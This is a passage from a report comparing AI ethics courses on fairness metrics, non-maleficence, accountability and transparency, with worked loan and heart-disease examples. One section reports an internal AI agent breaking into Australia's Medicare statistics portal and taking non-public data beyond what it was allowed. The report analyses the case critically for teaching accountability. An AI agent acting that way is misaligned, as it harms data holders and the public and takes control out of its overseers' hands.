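| | Group used | Group removed | Separate cut-offs |
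|---|---|---|---|
| Group A's share of approvals | 21% | 32% | 52% |
| TPR in A | 77% | 93% | 100% |
| TPR in B | 98% | 86% | 64% |
| Overall accuracy | 94.8% | 92.7% | 79.4% |

The model that uses group membership is a small decision tree, and learners can see in its flowchart that it approves people from B and refuses people from A within one income band. Removing group membership narrows the gap in approvals but reverses the gap in true positive rates, so deserving applicants from B are now approved less often than deserving applicants from A.

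Separate cut-offs nearly equalise the approvals, but they produce many wrong decisions. Based on the lesson's counts, about 20% of applicants in A and 58% in B deserve a card. With separate cut-offs, the lender accepts roughly 10,000 people in A who should be refused and turns away more than a third of the deserving people in B. A learner who has seen this is unlikely to think that a model can be made fair without trade-offs.

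The impossibility results rule out only some combinations of fairness metrics. The lender that approves 32 people in B satisfies equal opportunity, equalized odds and equal accuracy together, even though the base rates differ. With 20 approvals, it satisfies both equal opportunity and predictive parity. Kaggle therefore goes too far when it tells learners that it isn't possible in practice to optimise a model for more than one type of fairness.

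*Algorithmic Fairness Quiz* (Osterrieder, 2025) also misstates the theorem. One question attributes to Chouldechova a conflict between demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration. Her result concerns predictive parity and error rates, and she set demographic parity aside because she found it hard to justify for predicting crime.

*Algorithmic Fairness and Bias* (Osterrieder, 2025), from the same finance course, has a better exercise. A bank approves car loans for 75% of Asian applicants, 70% of white, 60% of Hispanic and 54% of Black applicants, and learners apply the four-fifths rule. The Black approval rate is 0.72 of the Asian rate, which fails, and the Hispanic rate is exactly 0.80 of it, which passes. The bank then claims that the differences reflect genuine credit risk. The ratio alone can't test that claim, so learners have to say what further analysis would and think about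 what data they would need.

At Georgia Tech, the case study on a refused loan comes in week 2, a week before the first lesson on fairness and long before the software tools. The last homework project is on fairness and bias. This order is sensible because students consider a person's grievance before they learn any formulas. They can then notice later that no metric covers everything they objected to in the case.

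UNESCO's fairness module starts by defining the affected groups and identifying the risks, then covers trade-offs, safeguards and ways to correct decisions. Kaggle, by contrast, gives learners the groups ready-made. But UNESCO's module has only videos and readings, and people can follow a video about trade-offs without being able to work one out. A ten-minute exercise with the loan table and a calculator would be a useful addition, and the project manager could do it without writing code.

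### What the formulas leave out

Raji and her co-authors argue that computer science keeps only the computable part of ethics, and fairness metrics are a good example. The loan table doesn't show why only 20 people in B would repay. Earlier lenders may have charged them higher interest, or a local employer may have closed. The table also omits how a refusal affects an applicant's life, whether she can appeal, and who decided to compare A with B. A lender could satisfy equalized odds while charging both groups ruinous interest.

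People who build the tools accept part of this. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning* treats fairness as something a metric can model but nobody can observe directly, like a teacher's effectiveness. The user then has to ask whether the metric captures what people mean by fairness in that particular case. Chouldechova likewise calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

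The best argument for teaching the metrics anyway is that they make a disagreement explicit. *Starting to think about AI Fairness* (Keydana, 2021) contrasts the assumption that recorded facts reflect what matters with the assumption that there is always a gap between the two. One member of the lender's credit committee might trust the repayment records, while another thinks they understate what people in B could repay on decent terms. Both might say they want fair lending and leave the meeting believing that they agree. Once they have to choose a metric, the first will probably ask for predictive parity and the second for closer approval rates. They can then see how many loans they disagree about, and that they could settle part of the argument by checking what terms earlier borrowers in B were offered.

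That works well for the committee but less well for the applicants, who see neither the counts nor the minutes. ProPublica could use false positive rates to criticize a company's product because it had the scores of thousands of defendants, whereas an applicant from group B has only a rejection letter.

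## Non-maleficence: the duty to avoid harm

A lender that charges two groups the same ruinous interest rate treats them equally but still harms both. The lender violates *non-maleficence*, the duty not to cause harm.

Non-maleficence comes from medical ethics. In the 4th century BCE Hippocrates told doctors "to help and do no harm", according to the University of Washington's *Principles of Bioethics*. In 1979 Tom Beauchamp and James Childress made non-maleficence one of the four principles in their textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. They count any setback to a patient as a harm, according to the medical magazine *Contemporary OB/GYN*, and almost everything doctors do hurts a little. The duty is therefore to avoid harming people without a good enough reason.

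### How it differs from doing good and from safety

*Beneficence* is the duty to do good. According to *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, rules of non-maleficence forbid certain actions, protect everyone equally and can justify legal punishment. Rules of beneficence require action and usually demand more, but they let us favour some people over others and seldom justify punishment. The philosopher Bernard Gert argued that nobody has a general duty to help, only duties that come with particular roles. Most moral philosophers accept both a duty to do good and a duty to avoid harm.

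A complaint that the city's heart-disease software frightens healthy residents with false alarms falls under non-maleficence, while a complaint that the city never offers anyone a check-up falls under beneficence.

Safety engineers work on something narrower than non-maleficence. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* lists reliability, performance, robustness and security as the core components of AI safety. These mostly concern whether a system does what its designers intended, including under attack. The American health-care algorithm harmed many sick Black patients even though it did what its manufacturer intended.

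*Nonmaleficence and Negative Constraints*, a chapter by DeGrazia and Millum (2021), describes a duty not to impose *excessive* risk, which isn't quite the same as a duty to reduce risk. Whether someone may impose a risk depends on how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and the reasons for imposing it. Throwing a rock on a crowded beach is probably wrong even if it hits nobody, but there is nothing wrong with opening a storm door despite the tiny risk of hitting a toddler. A supplier who has halved the number of false alarms may still be imposing too much risk if the city could get the same benefit from a safer system.

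### What counts as harm

DeGrazia and Millum define harming someone as making her worse off than she would have been without your intervention. In their example, a careless pharmacist gives a sick child only part of the prescribed dose. The child improves, but less than she would have with the full dose, so the pharmacist harmed her. If we compared her only with how she was before, we would miss this harm. The software could also harm a resident who was about to see a doctor but decided not to go after getting no letter.

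Lost opportunities are harder to judge than injuries. Someone who loses a job to a better candidate is worse off because that candidate applied, but fair competition isn't wrong. DeGrazia and Millum's rule therefore covers only opportunities and goods that people have a legitimate claim to. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Harms* describes an experimental hiring tool at Amazon that marked down CVs containing the word "women's". A woman could object to such a tool even if she would never have got the job, because she has a legitimate claim to fair consideration.

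Some wrongs leave nobody worse off. If a city employee reads a neighbour's health file out of curiosity and never mentions it, the neighbour may suffer no loss, but the employee has violated her privacy. A checklist that covers only harms could easily miss this violation. DeGrazia and Millum allow for such wrongs by treating rights separately from harm. They write that killing a man who was about to die anyway might violate his rights, even though it doesn't make him worse off on balance.

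Harm can also fall on a whole society. According to Thomas (2022), in *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual*, the number of people receiving unemployment benefits fell by 40% within three weeks of the introduction of ID.me, a service that checks claimants' identity. Some of those who stopped receiving benefits were presumably fraudsters, but it is unclear how many had a genuine claim. Besides the losses to genuine claimants, Thomas counts the hours the public spends on hold and the damage to trust in public services, which no single claimant could easily sue over. Many harms also stay hidden because, without reporting rules, developers have little incentive to publicise them, according to *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024).

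### Helsinki's second chapter and its alternatives

The University of Helsinki named its second chapter after non-maleficence but devotes most of it to the common good. The opening section, *What should we do?*, explains that AI ethics has concentrated on avoiding harm, often discussing it in terms of misuse, hacking, technical measures and risk management. The university thinks this oversimplifies deep problems, including what the common good is.

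In the next section, *The common good*, learners play the city's Chief Digital Officer and decide whether to adopt a system like the heart-disease software. They read a report that raises the problem of residents who refuse consent or can't give it. When a person passes out in the street, we call an ambulance without asking permission, but privacy rules may stop the city from contacting someone whose records suggest they are in danger. Is the city negligent if it has this information and does nothing?

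The course tells learners who say yes to the system because its benefits outweigh its risks that they were probably reasoning as utilitarians. It then teaches them to list the possible actions, estimate the benefits and harms of each, and choose the one whose benefits most exceed its harms, before presenting four objections.

- People value risks and benefits differently.
- The value of a thing changes with its use. Speed matters in a racing car, but safety matters more in a school bus.
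- Consequences are hard to foresee. Military robots might reduce casualties, but an enemy can fool them with altered images, and leaders may start wars more readily if robots take most of the physical risk.
- Benefits don't settle every moral question. A resident may have a right not to know that she is likely to fall ill.

The chapter ends with *What is "well-being"?*, which covers theories based on how people feel, on whether they grow and direct their own lives, and on how well they function in society. The same letter can lower well-being under one theory and raise it under another, since a warning might make a resident feel worse yet give her more control over her life.

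Utilitarianism is an odd choice for a chapter on non-maleficence. Utilitarians add benefits and harms into one total, so they give the duty not to harm no special weight. Learners read good objections to this approach but don't get another method for deciding when a harm is off limits. The later chapter on human rights is a better place to look for one.

UNESCO's module on proportionality teaches the kind of risk management that the Helsinki course treats as insufficient. It covers how to assess and reduce risks while protecting fundamental rights and enabling innovation. Proportionality, a test from human rights law, does add the principle that a measure should go no further than its aim requires. Under this test, the city would have to consider whether it needs everybody's health files or could simply invite everyone over 50.

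The University of Cambridge's classroom course teaches non-maleficence and beneficence as separate duties. Students connect non-maleficence with technical robustness and safety, using cases from biosecurity and social media, and connect beneficence with social and environmental well-being. They also study the limits of principles, such as conflicts that nobody can resolve.

The Alan Turing Institute starts from harms instead of duties and sorts them into six kinds: loss of autonomy and human connection, poor or dangerous results, discrimination, wider global divides, breaches of privacy and security, and damage to the biosphere. One example of a global divide is the travel bans South Africa faced after its scientists identified the Omicron variant of the coronavirus. AI didn't cause those bans, so the category seems too loose for judging a particular system. The list is still useful to someone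 who would otherwise think only of patients and customers, because it includes the environment.

### Three hard cases

Suppose that 1,000 residents will develop heart disease, 900 from the majority and 100 from a minority with few records in the training data. Doctors currently spot half of each group in time, or 500 people. The software finds 80% of the majority and 40% of the minority, or 760 people in total, and doctors rely on it and stop checking for themselves. A utilitarian would approve because 260 more people are diagnosed in time. But at least ten people in the minority whom doctors would have spotted now go undiagnosed, so the city has harmed them. Non-maleficence gives the city a strong reason to look for another option. If doctors keep up their own checks for the minority, the city finds 770 people and neither group does worse than before.

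If the software found 55% of the minority, the group would be better off than before but would gain much less than the majority. The teaching page *List of Harms* would classify this as a "quality-of-service harm", in which a system fails some groups more often than others. Under DeGrazia and Millum's definition, the group as a whole hasn't suffered harm, and its complaint is about fairness.

A *dual-use* tool is one that people can use to help or to harm. A model that predicts which molecules are poisonous helps chemists discard dangerous drugs, but it could also help someone find a poison. The rule against excessive risk applies to the model's developer, even if she harms nobody herself, because she can foresee the misuse. She has to weigh the likelihood and severity of that misuse against the benefits, and consider whether limiting access to known laboratories would preserve most of those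 benefits.

A developer might argue that a rival will publish the same model anyway, so her publishing it makes nobody worse off. The rival can make the same argument. DeGrazia and Millum discuss a similar puzzle, in which a man dies of a brain aneurysm one second before a firing squad would have shot him. They accept that the aneurysm alone didn't harm him, but the aneurysm and the bullets together did, and anyone who could prevent both would have a reason to do so. By the same reasoning, the two developers can together cause a harm that neither causes alone, which is a good argument for an agreement between them or a law that binds both.

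The last case is a decision not to deploy a useful system. This avoids false alarms, so non-maleficence seems to favour it, but some residents will fall ill when a letter would have prevented it. DeGrazia and Millum hold people responsible for a harm only if they caused it or had a duty to prevent it. A software company with no contract probably has no such duty to Helsinki's residents, but a city that runs the health service and holds the records may well have one.

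Under one influential test in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person has a duty to help when someone else risks a serious loss, the help is necessary and likely to work, and the burden on the helper is small. If the software is accurate and cheap, the city might meet these conditions. It would still have to respect the right not to know. It could write to everybody and offer a score to those who want one, instead of sending bad news to people who hadn't asked for it.

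### Can principles guide AI at all?

Helsinki's chapter opens with a quotation from Brent Mittelstadt, an Oxford researcher. His paper *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) compares AI with medicine. He argues that principles guide medicine because it has common aims, professional norms, proven methods and legal accountability. AI development lacks these, he says, so principles alone are unlikely to guide it as effectively.

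Doctors and patients broadly share the aim of improving the patient's health. Doctors also have a *fiduciary* duty to patients, meaning that they must put patients' interests first, whereas AI companies owe theirs to shareholders. *Why "do no harm"?*, an article on medical ethics, supports this contrast by arguing that a doctor's duty not to harm comes from the fiduciary relationship. Hospitals have budgets and companies develop many drugs, but Mittelstadt argues that strict regulation protects patients from those pressures. He concedes that public bodies may have an implicit commitment to the public, so the contrast is weaker for a city than for an insurer.

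Medicine's professional norms are old and detailed. The American Medical Association's first code dates from 1847, and abuses forced later changes. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. AI developers come from many fields, and their codes are short and abstract, perhaps only because AI is young. Mittelstadt accepts that standards could improve, but he expects this to be difficult because large teams build the systems and may never see the people they hurt. His history also weakens the contrast with medicine, since the profession had already had a code for decades when the Tuskegee study took place.

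The premise about methods concerns how a principle becomes a specific requirement. "Do no harm" might become "leave no group worse off than under current care", and then "find at least half of the future patients in every group". Agreeing on the principle doesn't justify either requirement, and Mittelstadt argues that each step needs its own defence. Hospitals have ethics committees and precedents for this. When Mittelstadt wrote, AI had methods too, such as value-sensitive design, which brings the values of affected people into the design process, but researchers had tried them mostly in universities. Developers have since gained more software and assessment procedures, including some that these courses teach, but having more tools doesn't meet Mittelstadt's demand for methods that are proven to work.

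Accountability has changed most. Programmers can keep working after a computing society expels them, whereas negligent doctors can lose their licences. Mittelstadt cites a review which found that codes of ethics reduced misconduct only when organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture. The European Union's AI Act now bans some uses of AI and sets binding requirements for high-risk ones, backed by fines. It doesn't adopt Mittelstadt's suggestion of licensing developers of high-risk systems, or oblige developers to put users' interests first. But its preamble refers to ethical guidelines that the European Commission's expert group published in 2019, which suggests that even rather vague principles can influence law.

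Even if all the premises hold, the conclusion is modest, because principles alone don't guarantee ethical medicine either. The comparison also shows only that the four conditions help in medicine, not that every field needs all of them.

In *The uselessness of AI ethics*, Munn (2023) calls AI principles meaningless because people dispute their terms, isolated because industry and education largely ignore ethics, and toothless because breaking them has no consequences. These criticisms fit many guidelines, but they don't make principles useless, because their writers can define terms more carefully and legislators can add penalties. University courses partly address the isolation but do nothing about the lack of penalties.

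Seger's *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* defends principles for their influence on the culture of organisations. She thinks they soon run into problems as a starting point for detailed rules. A summary by the Prindle Institute (2022) emphasises their use as a starting point more than she does.

### What the exercises prepare people to do

After Helsinki's chapter, the project manager should be able to write a better memo about the heart-disease software. She could list who gains and who loses, including residents who can't consent, and explain why doing nothing also needs a justification. She could practise on a system from her job in the peer-reviewed exercise on AI in use. She would be less prepared to estimate how likely a harm is or to decide when a risk is excessive.

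UNESCO's module includes practical frameworks for that, but like the fairness module, it has only videos and readings, so she could finish it without assessing any systems.

The Alan Turing Institute's course includes work closer to the project manager's job. According to *About this Course*, participants learn about stakeholder impact assessment, which means working out in advance whom a system could affect and how. The activities suit group discussion best, and the institute limited a live five-day version on Zoom to 30 people. In such a group, somebody might notice the ten patients whom the software would miss. The project manager could then recommend that doctors keep doing their own checks, but her employer would still decide whether to pay for them.

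## Accountability and transparency: who answers for an AI system

Suppose the project manager's employer won't pay for those checks, and one of the ten patients has a heart attack. His family want to know who will answer for it. The supplier trained the model, the city bought it and chose the cut-off, and his doctor relied on it.

Accountability is the obligation to explain a system's effects and bear the consequences. It is easy to confuse with three other ideas. The University of Helsinki's chapter on accountability starts with parking control in Amsterdam, where software suggests fines and a human inspector decides. If mud on a number plate makes the software misread it, the wrong driver could be fined.

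- *Causal responsibility* means having contributed to an outcome. Both the mud and the software helped cause the fine.
- *Blame* is the judgement that someone acted wrongly. An inspector who approved the fine without looking at the photo may deserve it, but the mud can't.
- *Legal liability* is what the law makes someone pay or suffer. The city might have to refund the driver even if everyone was careful.
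- *Accountability* means that the city owes the driver an explanation and a correction, whoever was to blame.

Writers don't always distinguish these. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, notes that people use "accountability" in widely varying ways in discussions of AI. Part of the trouble is that responsibility can concern the past or the future, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains. We may want to know who was at fault for an accident, or what somebody ought to do from now on. The family want to know who was at fault, while the project manager, writing her memo before anything has gone wrong, needs to settle who will do what.

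### Helsinki's third chapter

The University of Helsinki's *What is accountability?* covers moral but not legal responsibility. It distinguishes who is accountable for an effect from accountability as a feature of the society that produces and uses AI, and as a feature of the AI system itself.

According to the University of Helsinki's *Algorithms and accountability*, software can't be to blame because it is a cause and not a moral agent. A moral agent can act with right and wrong in mind. The university's *Who should be blamed* adds that a moral agent must govern itself without manipulation, have desires that are authentically its own, and be able to predict and compare the consequences of its actions.

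People are also responsible for some *omissions*, the things they fail to do. The university teaches that omissions are less bad than acts, though philosophers dispute this. It also teaches that we are responsible only for what we "deliberately and knowingly" chose to do or omit, which is too narrow. A nurse who forgets to check a patient's allergies hasn't chosen to omit anything, but we blame her because she should have remembered. Most harm from AI probably involves this sort of carelessness, so learners who apply the rule strictly will excuse too many people.

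In Amsterdam the inspector makes the final decision and takes responsibility for it. But when software takes part in many decisions across an organisation, it becomes hard to say where a human could step in, according to the University of Helsinki's *The problem of individuating responsibilities*. Software can also put pressure on the person. The university's example is a car that beeps until the driver fastens the seat belt. An inspector is under similar pressure if the software requires a written reason when she rejects a fine but not when she approves one. She still makes the final decision, but the software's designers share responsibility for it.

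### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody is to blame.

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. A learning system's behaviour depends on what it picks up from data, so in some cases neither its makers nor its users have that control or foresight.
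3. The system isn't a moral agent, so it can't deserve blame either.
4. Therefore nobody deserves blame for some of the harms that learning systems cause.

Matthias called this a *responsibility gap*. He thought society could avoid it only by giving up such machines, which he considered unrealistic.

The usual objection is that the second step demands too much foresight. Somebody chose to deploy the system, and that person can be asked to justify the choice even if nobody could predict what the system would do. The owner of an aggressive dog who lets it off the lead can be blamed if it bites someone, because she could foresee that it might, even if she couldn't foresee who the victim would be. Engineers likewise know that models make mistakes, even though they can't predict each output, and they control how much they test a model and what they allow it to do.

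This objection works better for reckless deployment than for bad luck. Suppose a company tests its software thoroughly, limits its use and monitors it, and the software still injures someone in a way no expert had imagined. It is hard to find anyone to blame. But the same is true when a well-maintained bridge collapses in an unprecedented storm, and people don't usually conclude that building bridges should be forbidden.

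Another reply is that accountability doesn't require blame. The law can make a company compensate victims even when it took every reasonable precaution, and the company can still owe them an explanation. Matthias's defenders can answer that victims want more than money. A widow, for example, may want somebody to admit having done wrong.

The *problem of many hands* arises when so many people contribute to a harm that none of them seems responsible for it. It would arise even if the machine were perfectly predictable. In the heart-disease example, an engineer at the supplier chose the label, a manager approved a dataset with few minority patients, a city official set the cut-off and a doctor stopped checking for herself. Each can say, with some justification, that the harm wouldn't have happened without the others.

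Assigning duties in writing might solve that problem, but more philosophy won't. Before the launch, the city could name one official who must check the results for each group every three months and who can suspend the software. If she doesn't check, she has failed at a specific duty. Her employer may not let her suspend the software, however, even if she has the authority on paper.

### Tempe, 2018

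On 18 March 2018 a test car driven by Uber's software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The University of Texas teaches the case in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Accountability Case Study* (2025), which quotes a list of who or what might be responsible from Borg and her co-authors' book *Moral AI*: Herzberg herself, Vasquez, the car, Uber, its safety managers, its engineers and the Arizona officials who had allowed the tests.

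Federal investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone. They also found that the software had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash but kept changing its classification of her, and that it was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. It had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, although people are bad at monitoring a machine that nearly always works.

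Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber had no criminal liability. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash.

This is a case of many hands rather than a responsibility gap, because several people had control over the risk, and the risk of hitting a pedestrian at night was easy to foresee. Only the operator, the person nearest the crash, faced criminal liability. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in that position a "moral crumple zone", because the operator absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs an impact. Vasquez may well have deserved blame, since watching the road was her job, but that doesn't reduce the blame Uber's managers deserve for leaving one bored person as the last safeguard.

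The case also shows why relying on a human inspector, as Amsterdam does, is risky. A learner who recommends human review for the heart-disease software might feel that she has dealt with accountability when she has only chosen who will take the blame. She should also check that the reviewer has the time and information to disagree with the software's output.

### The Medicare portal, 2026

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal AI agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it first tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence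 that the agent had accessed patients' records.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. It notified Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It sent the email to an address for tips from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

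Unlike the Tempe crash, this case seems to fit Matthias's argument well. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have told the agent to break in. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie explains that an agent has no legal personality and so can't have intent. A prosecutor would have to prove that a person or company had the required intention or knowledge, which is very difficult if the operator neither directed nor foresaw what the agent did.

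In the same article, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, says OpenAI could easily have prevented the breach by disconnecting the computer from the internet. He wants Australia to prosecute the company. Dana McKay of RMIT University says it is disingenuous to call the agent "misaligned", since developers program such models to overcome obstacles. Both make a good case that OpenAI was careless. But many computer crimes require intent, so a company can deserve blame without having committed one. It is still unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government* (2026).

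The Australian government's response would close part of that gap. Its review recommended considering a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A company would commit the offence if it was responsible for developing a model that did harm and hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent that harm. Prosecutors would no longer need to show that anyone intended a break-in, only that the precautions were inadequate. The government has accepted the recommendation but hasn't yet passed a law. It also plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents quickly.

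A company can be open about a mistake without facing much consequence for it. OpenAI has apologised for both the breach and its slow response, so it has met some of its obligation to explain, though late. But it had faced no charges when the government announced its plans in November.

### Helsinki's fourth chapter

The University of Helsinki's *Transparency in AI* opens the chapter on transparency with MYFACE, an imaginary facial recognition system at an airport. MYFACE starts classifying harmless travellers as dangerous, and several innocent people are arrested.

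The university gives three reasons for wanting to know why an AI system produced a result. People need a justification for decisions that affect them so that they can appeal. They also have a right to know what a system infers about them. Finally, anyone who releases a technology has a duty, within reason, to understand what it may do, so "we can't understand now what it will do" is no excuse for releasing a harmful system. The last reason partly answers Matthias, because it treats some ignorance as a failure of duty. By this standard, Uber's managers could hardly defend themselves by saying that they hadn't examined how their software handled jaywalkers.

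The University of Helsinki's *What is transparency?* distinguishes a system's transparency from its *comprehensibility*, which means that the people affected can understand how it reached a decision. A system is transparent to the extent that someone could follow the whole model, understand its individual parts or inspect its algorithm. To show how little transparency may help, the page prints computer code with hardly any explanation. The code draws a random sample of 2,000 people from a larger list, but a learner who has never programmed is unlikely to work that out.

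An alternative is to tell people the smallest change that would alter the decision. If software refuses someone a social benefit, it could show her the highest salary at which she would have qualified. This is useful if the software assessed her correctly, but if it made a mistake, she doesn't need that figure. The university says investigators then need to perform an "autopsy" to find the cause inside the system, which they can't do by changing the inputs and watching the outputs.

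Openness also has risks. The University of Helsinki's *Transparency and the risks of openness* calls for a balance between transparency and security, and Carnegie Mellon University's *Transparency and Accountability*, a lecture for engineers, has students discuss when people could use transparency to game a system. If a tax office published which patterns trigger an inspection, some taxpayers would avoid those patterns and keep cheating.

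### Model cards, explanations and audits

Courses teach several instruments for making systems more transparent. They record different things for different readers.

| Instrument | What it records | Who reads it | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Intended uses, data, test results by group, known limits | Buyers and other developers | Whether buyers respect the intended uses |
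| Explanation method | Which inputs influenced one output, or what would have changed it | Engineers, officials, affected people | Whether the label and the cut-off were sensible |
| Audit | Results of checks against a chosen standard | The client or a regulator, and the public if published | Faults outside the standard, or later changes |
| Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Officials' answers about a system's purpose, data, effects and safeguards | Officials and the public | How well the system performs |

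A *model card* is a short document that a developer publishes with a model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019, and Kaggle's ethics course has a lesson on it. A good card for the heart-disease software would show that it finds 80% of future patients in the majority group and 40% in the minority group. The project manager could act on that without understanding the model. But the developer writes the card, so it may leave out tests with embarrassing results.

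*Explanation methods* estimate why a model gave a particular output. One common kind assigns each input a share of the score, so a resident might learn that her blood pressure raised her score by 0.06 and her age by 0.04. These figures usually come from a second calculation that approximates the model, and the approximation can be wrong. The Mozilla Foundation's *AI Transparency in Practice* found generally low trust in such tools. It recommends building an interpretable model from the start where people must be able to trace a decision. For the heart-disease software, that could be a points table a doctor can add up by hand.

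In an *audit*, someone who ideally doesn't work for the supplier checks a system against a standard. The result depends heavily on the standard. The American health-care algorithm would have passed an audit of whether it predicted costs accurately but failed an audit of whether it ranked patients by illness. The project manager should therefore ask what the auditor tested before asking whether the software passed.

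### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

The Montreal MOOC teaches the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that Canadian federal departments must complete for automated decision systems. It covers any system that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client (Government of Canada, 2025). Cities don't have to complete it, but the tool is free and open source, and the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* invites people outside the government to use it. The project manager could try it on the heart-disease software in an evening.

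The current version has 65 questions about risk and 41 about *mitigation*, the measures that reduce risk. The maximum scores below come from the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2026), but the scores for the heart-disease software are invented.

| Risk area | What officials have to say about it | Maximum | Heart-disease software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Why they want to automate, and whether the system serves disadvantaged groups | 22 | 11 |
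| System | What it can do, who built it and who is accountable for it | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its outputs and keeps learning in use | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | What kind of decision it makes or supports | 8 | 4 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health, privacy and income, and whether they are reversible | 52 | 26 |
| Data | Whether it uses personal information, and how they reduce bias | 55 | 34 |
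| Total | | 169 | 92 |

The heart-disease software scores 92 out of 169, or 54%, which puts it in Level III, "high impact". Level I covers scores up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75% and Level IV anything higher.

The next questions cover mitigation, including consultation, data quality, audit trails and ways to appeal, and are worth up to 77 points. A project that earns at least 80% of those points (62) gets 15% off its risk score. The city's score would fall from 92 to about 78, or 46%, and the software would drop to Level II. With 61 points it would get no reduction, so a department close to the threshold has a strong incentive to earn one more point.

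The level determines the safeguards. At Level III the Canadian directive requires a human to make the final decision, while a Level II system can decide without one. Peer review is also more demanding at higher levels. Other requirements apply at every level, including legal advice, testing, monitoring and a way for people to challenge decisions. Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, then publish the final result and keep it up to date.

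The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* includes an example from the low end of the risk scale, a tool that helps officials manage their workload of claims. The tool received a risk score of 30 on an earlier version of the questionnaire, which put it in Level I. That level did not require peer review or notice to the people affected. Claimants could find the published assessment, but only if they already suspected that software was involved.

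Officials who don't know the answer to a question on the questionnaire must choose the option with the lowest score. For mitigation questions this is cautious, because they get no credit for a safeguard they aren't sure about. For risk questions, however, a missing answer can make a system look less risky than it is. If the project manager couldn't get answers from the supplier to questions worth eight of the software's 92 points, the score would fall to 84, just under 50%, and the software would move to Level II.

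A score also doesn't specify how well a department has to carry out each safeguard. A witness who had worked on the directive told Canadian parliamentarians that departments wanted to know what standard they had to meet, but nobody had developed one, according to openparliament.ca. The government treats the assessment as a work in progress and has changed its criteria and scoring, according to World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. A course recorded in 2020 will therefore teach an outdated version. The list of questions may be the most useful lesson for a learner, because it would prompt her to find out who is accountable for the system before the city buys it.

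### When transparency leads to accountability

People often call for transparency because they assume it produces accountability. *AI and transparency* (Aula and Erkkilä, 2024) examines this assumption critically. The Medicare breach gives a reason to doubt it. OpenAI disclosed the breach by email, but the agency took a day and a half to notice the message, and the laws in place may not have covered the breach. Information helps hold someone to account only if it reaches a person who can understand it and has the power to demand a response.

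That person needn't be the one affected. Ethics Unwrapped's *The Black Box* (2026), a set of discussion questions for students, compares using AI with driving a car without knowing how its catalytic converter works. Drivers can do this because mechanics and inspectors know how it works and can order repairs. Residents of Helsinki could likewise rely on an auditor who understands the heart-disease software, as long as the city has to act on the auditor's findings.

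Accountability is also possible without much transparency. Walmsley suggests in *AI and the Value of Transparency* that people should at least be able to contest the outputs of a system that nobody can fully understand. A driver can get an undeserved parking fine cancelled by sending an official a photo of her car, without knowing how the software read her plate. This works much less well for the man who had the heart attack, because he received no letter and so never knew there was a decision to contest.

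### Whether the courses cover AI agents

None of the seven chapters in the University of Helsinki's course is about AI agents. The course comes closest at the end of its Amsterdam example, where learners consider who will take responsibility if software replaces the inspector. Much of the chapter containing that example still applies to AI agents, because the people who deploy them are moral agents in the philosophical sense, while the systems themselves are not.

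The instruments need more work. A model card can't show what an agent did at 4 a.m. on 19 June. To find that out, somebody has to read a log of its actions. OpenAI evidently had enough records to reconstruct the breach, but it didn't review them until weeks later. Canada's questionnaire might not apply, because an agent researching medical spending makes no administrative decision about anyone.

A teacher could fill some of this gap in one class using the published timeline of the Medicare breach. Students could mark each point where someone might have prevented the harm or reported it sooner, starting with the decision to connect the agent to the internet, and then write down who should have been responsible for doing so.

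## What learners gain, as measured by tests and surveys

Students who work through the timeline of the Medicare breach know that something went wrong and only have to find out where. At work, nobody tells them that there is a fault to find. An ethics course can therefore teach students to locate a known fault without teaching them to notice one unprompted, so it helps to separate five outcomes.

| Outcome | What the project manager would do | How a researcher could measure it |
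|---|---|---|
| Knowing a concept | Explain the difference between a false positive and a false negative | A multiple-choice test |
| Noticing an issue | Spot the gap in the "no diagnosis" records while reading a supplier's brochure | Give her the brochure without mentioning ethics and record what she raises |
| Saying what she would do | Write that she would ask for test results for each group | A vignette, which is a short written scenario with a question |
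| Deciding differently | Advise against the purchase when the supplier refuses to give them | Compare the decisions of trained and untrained people |
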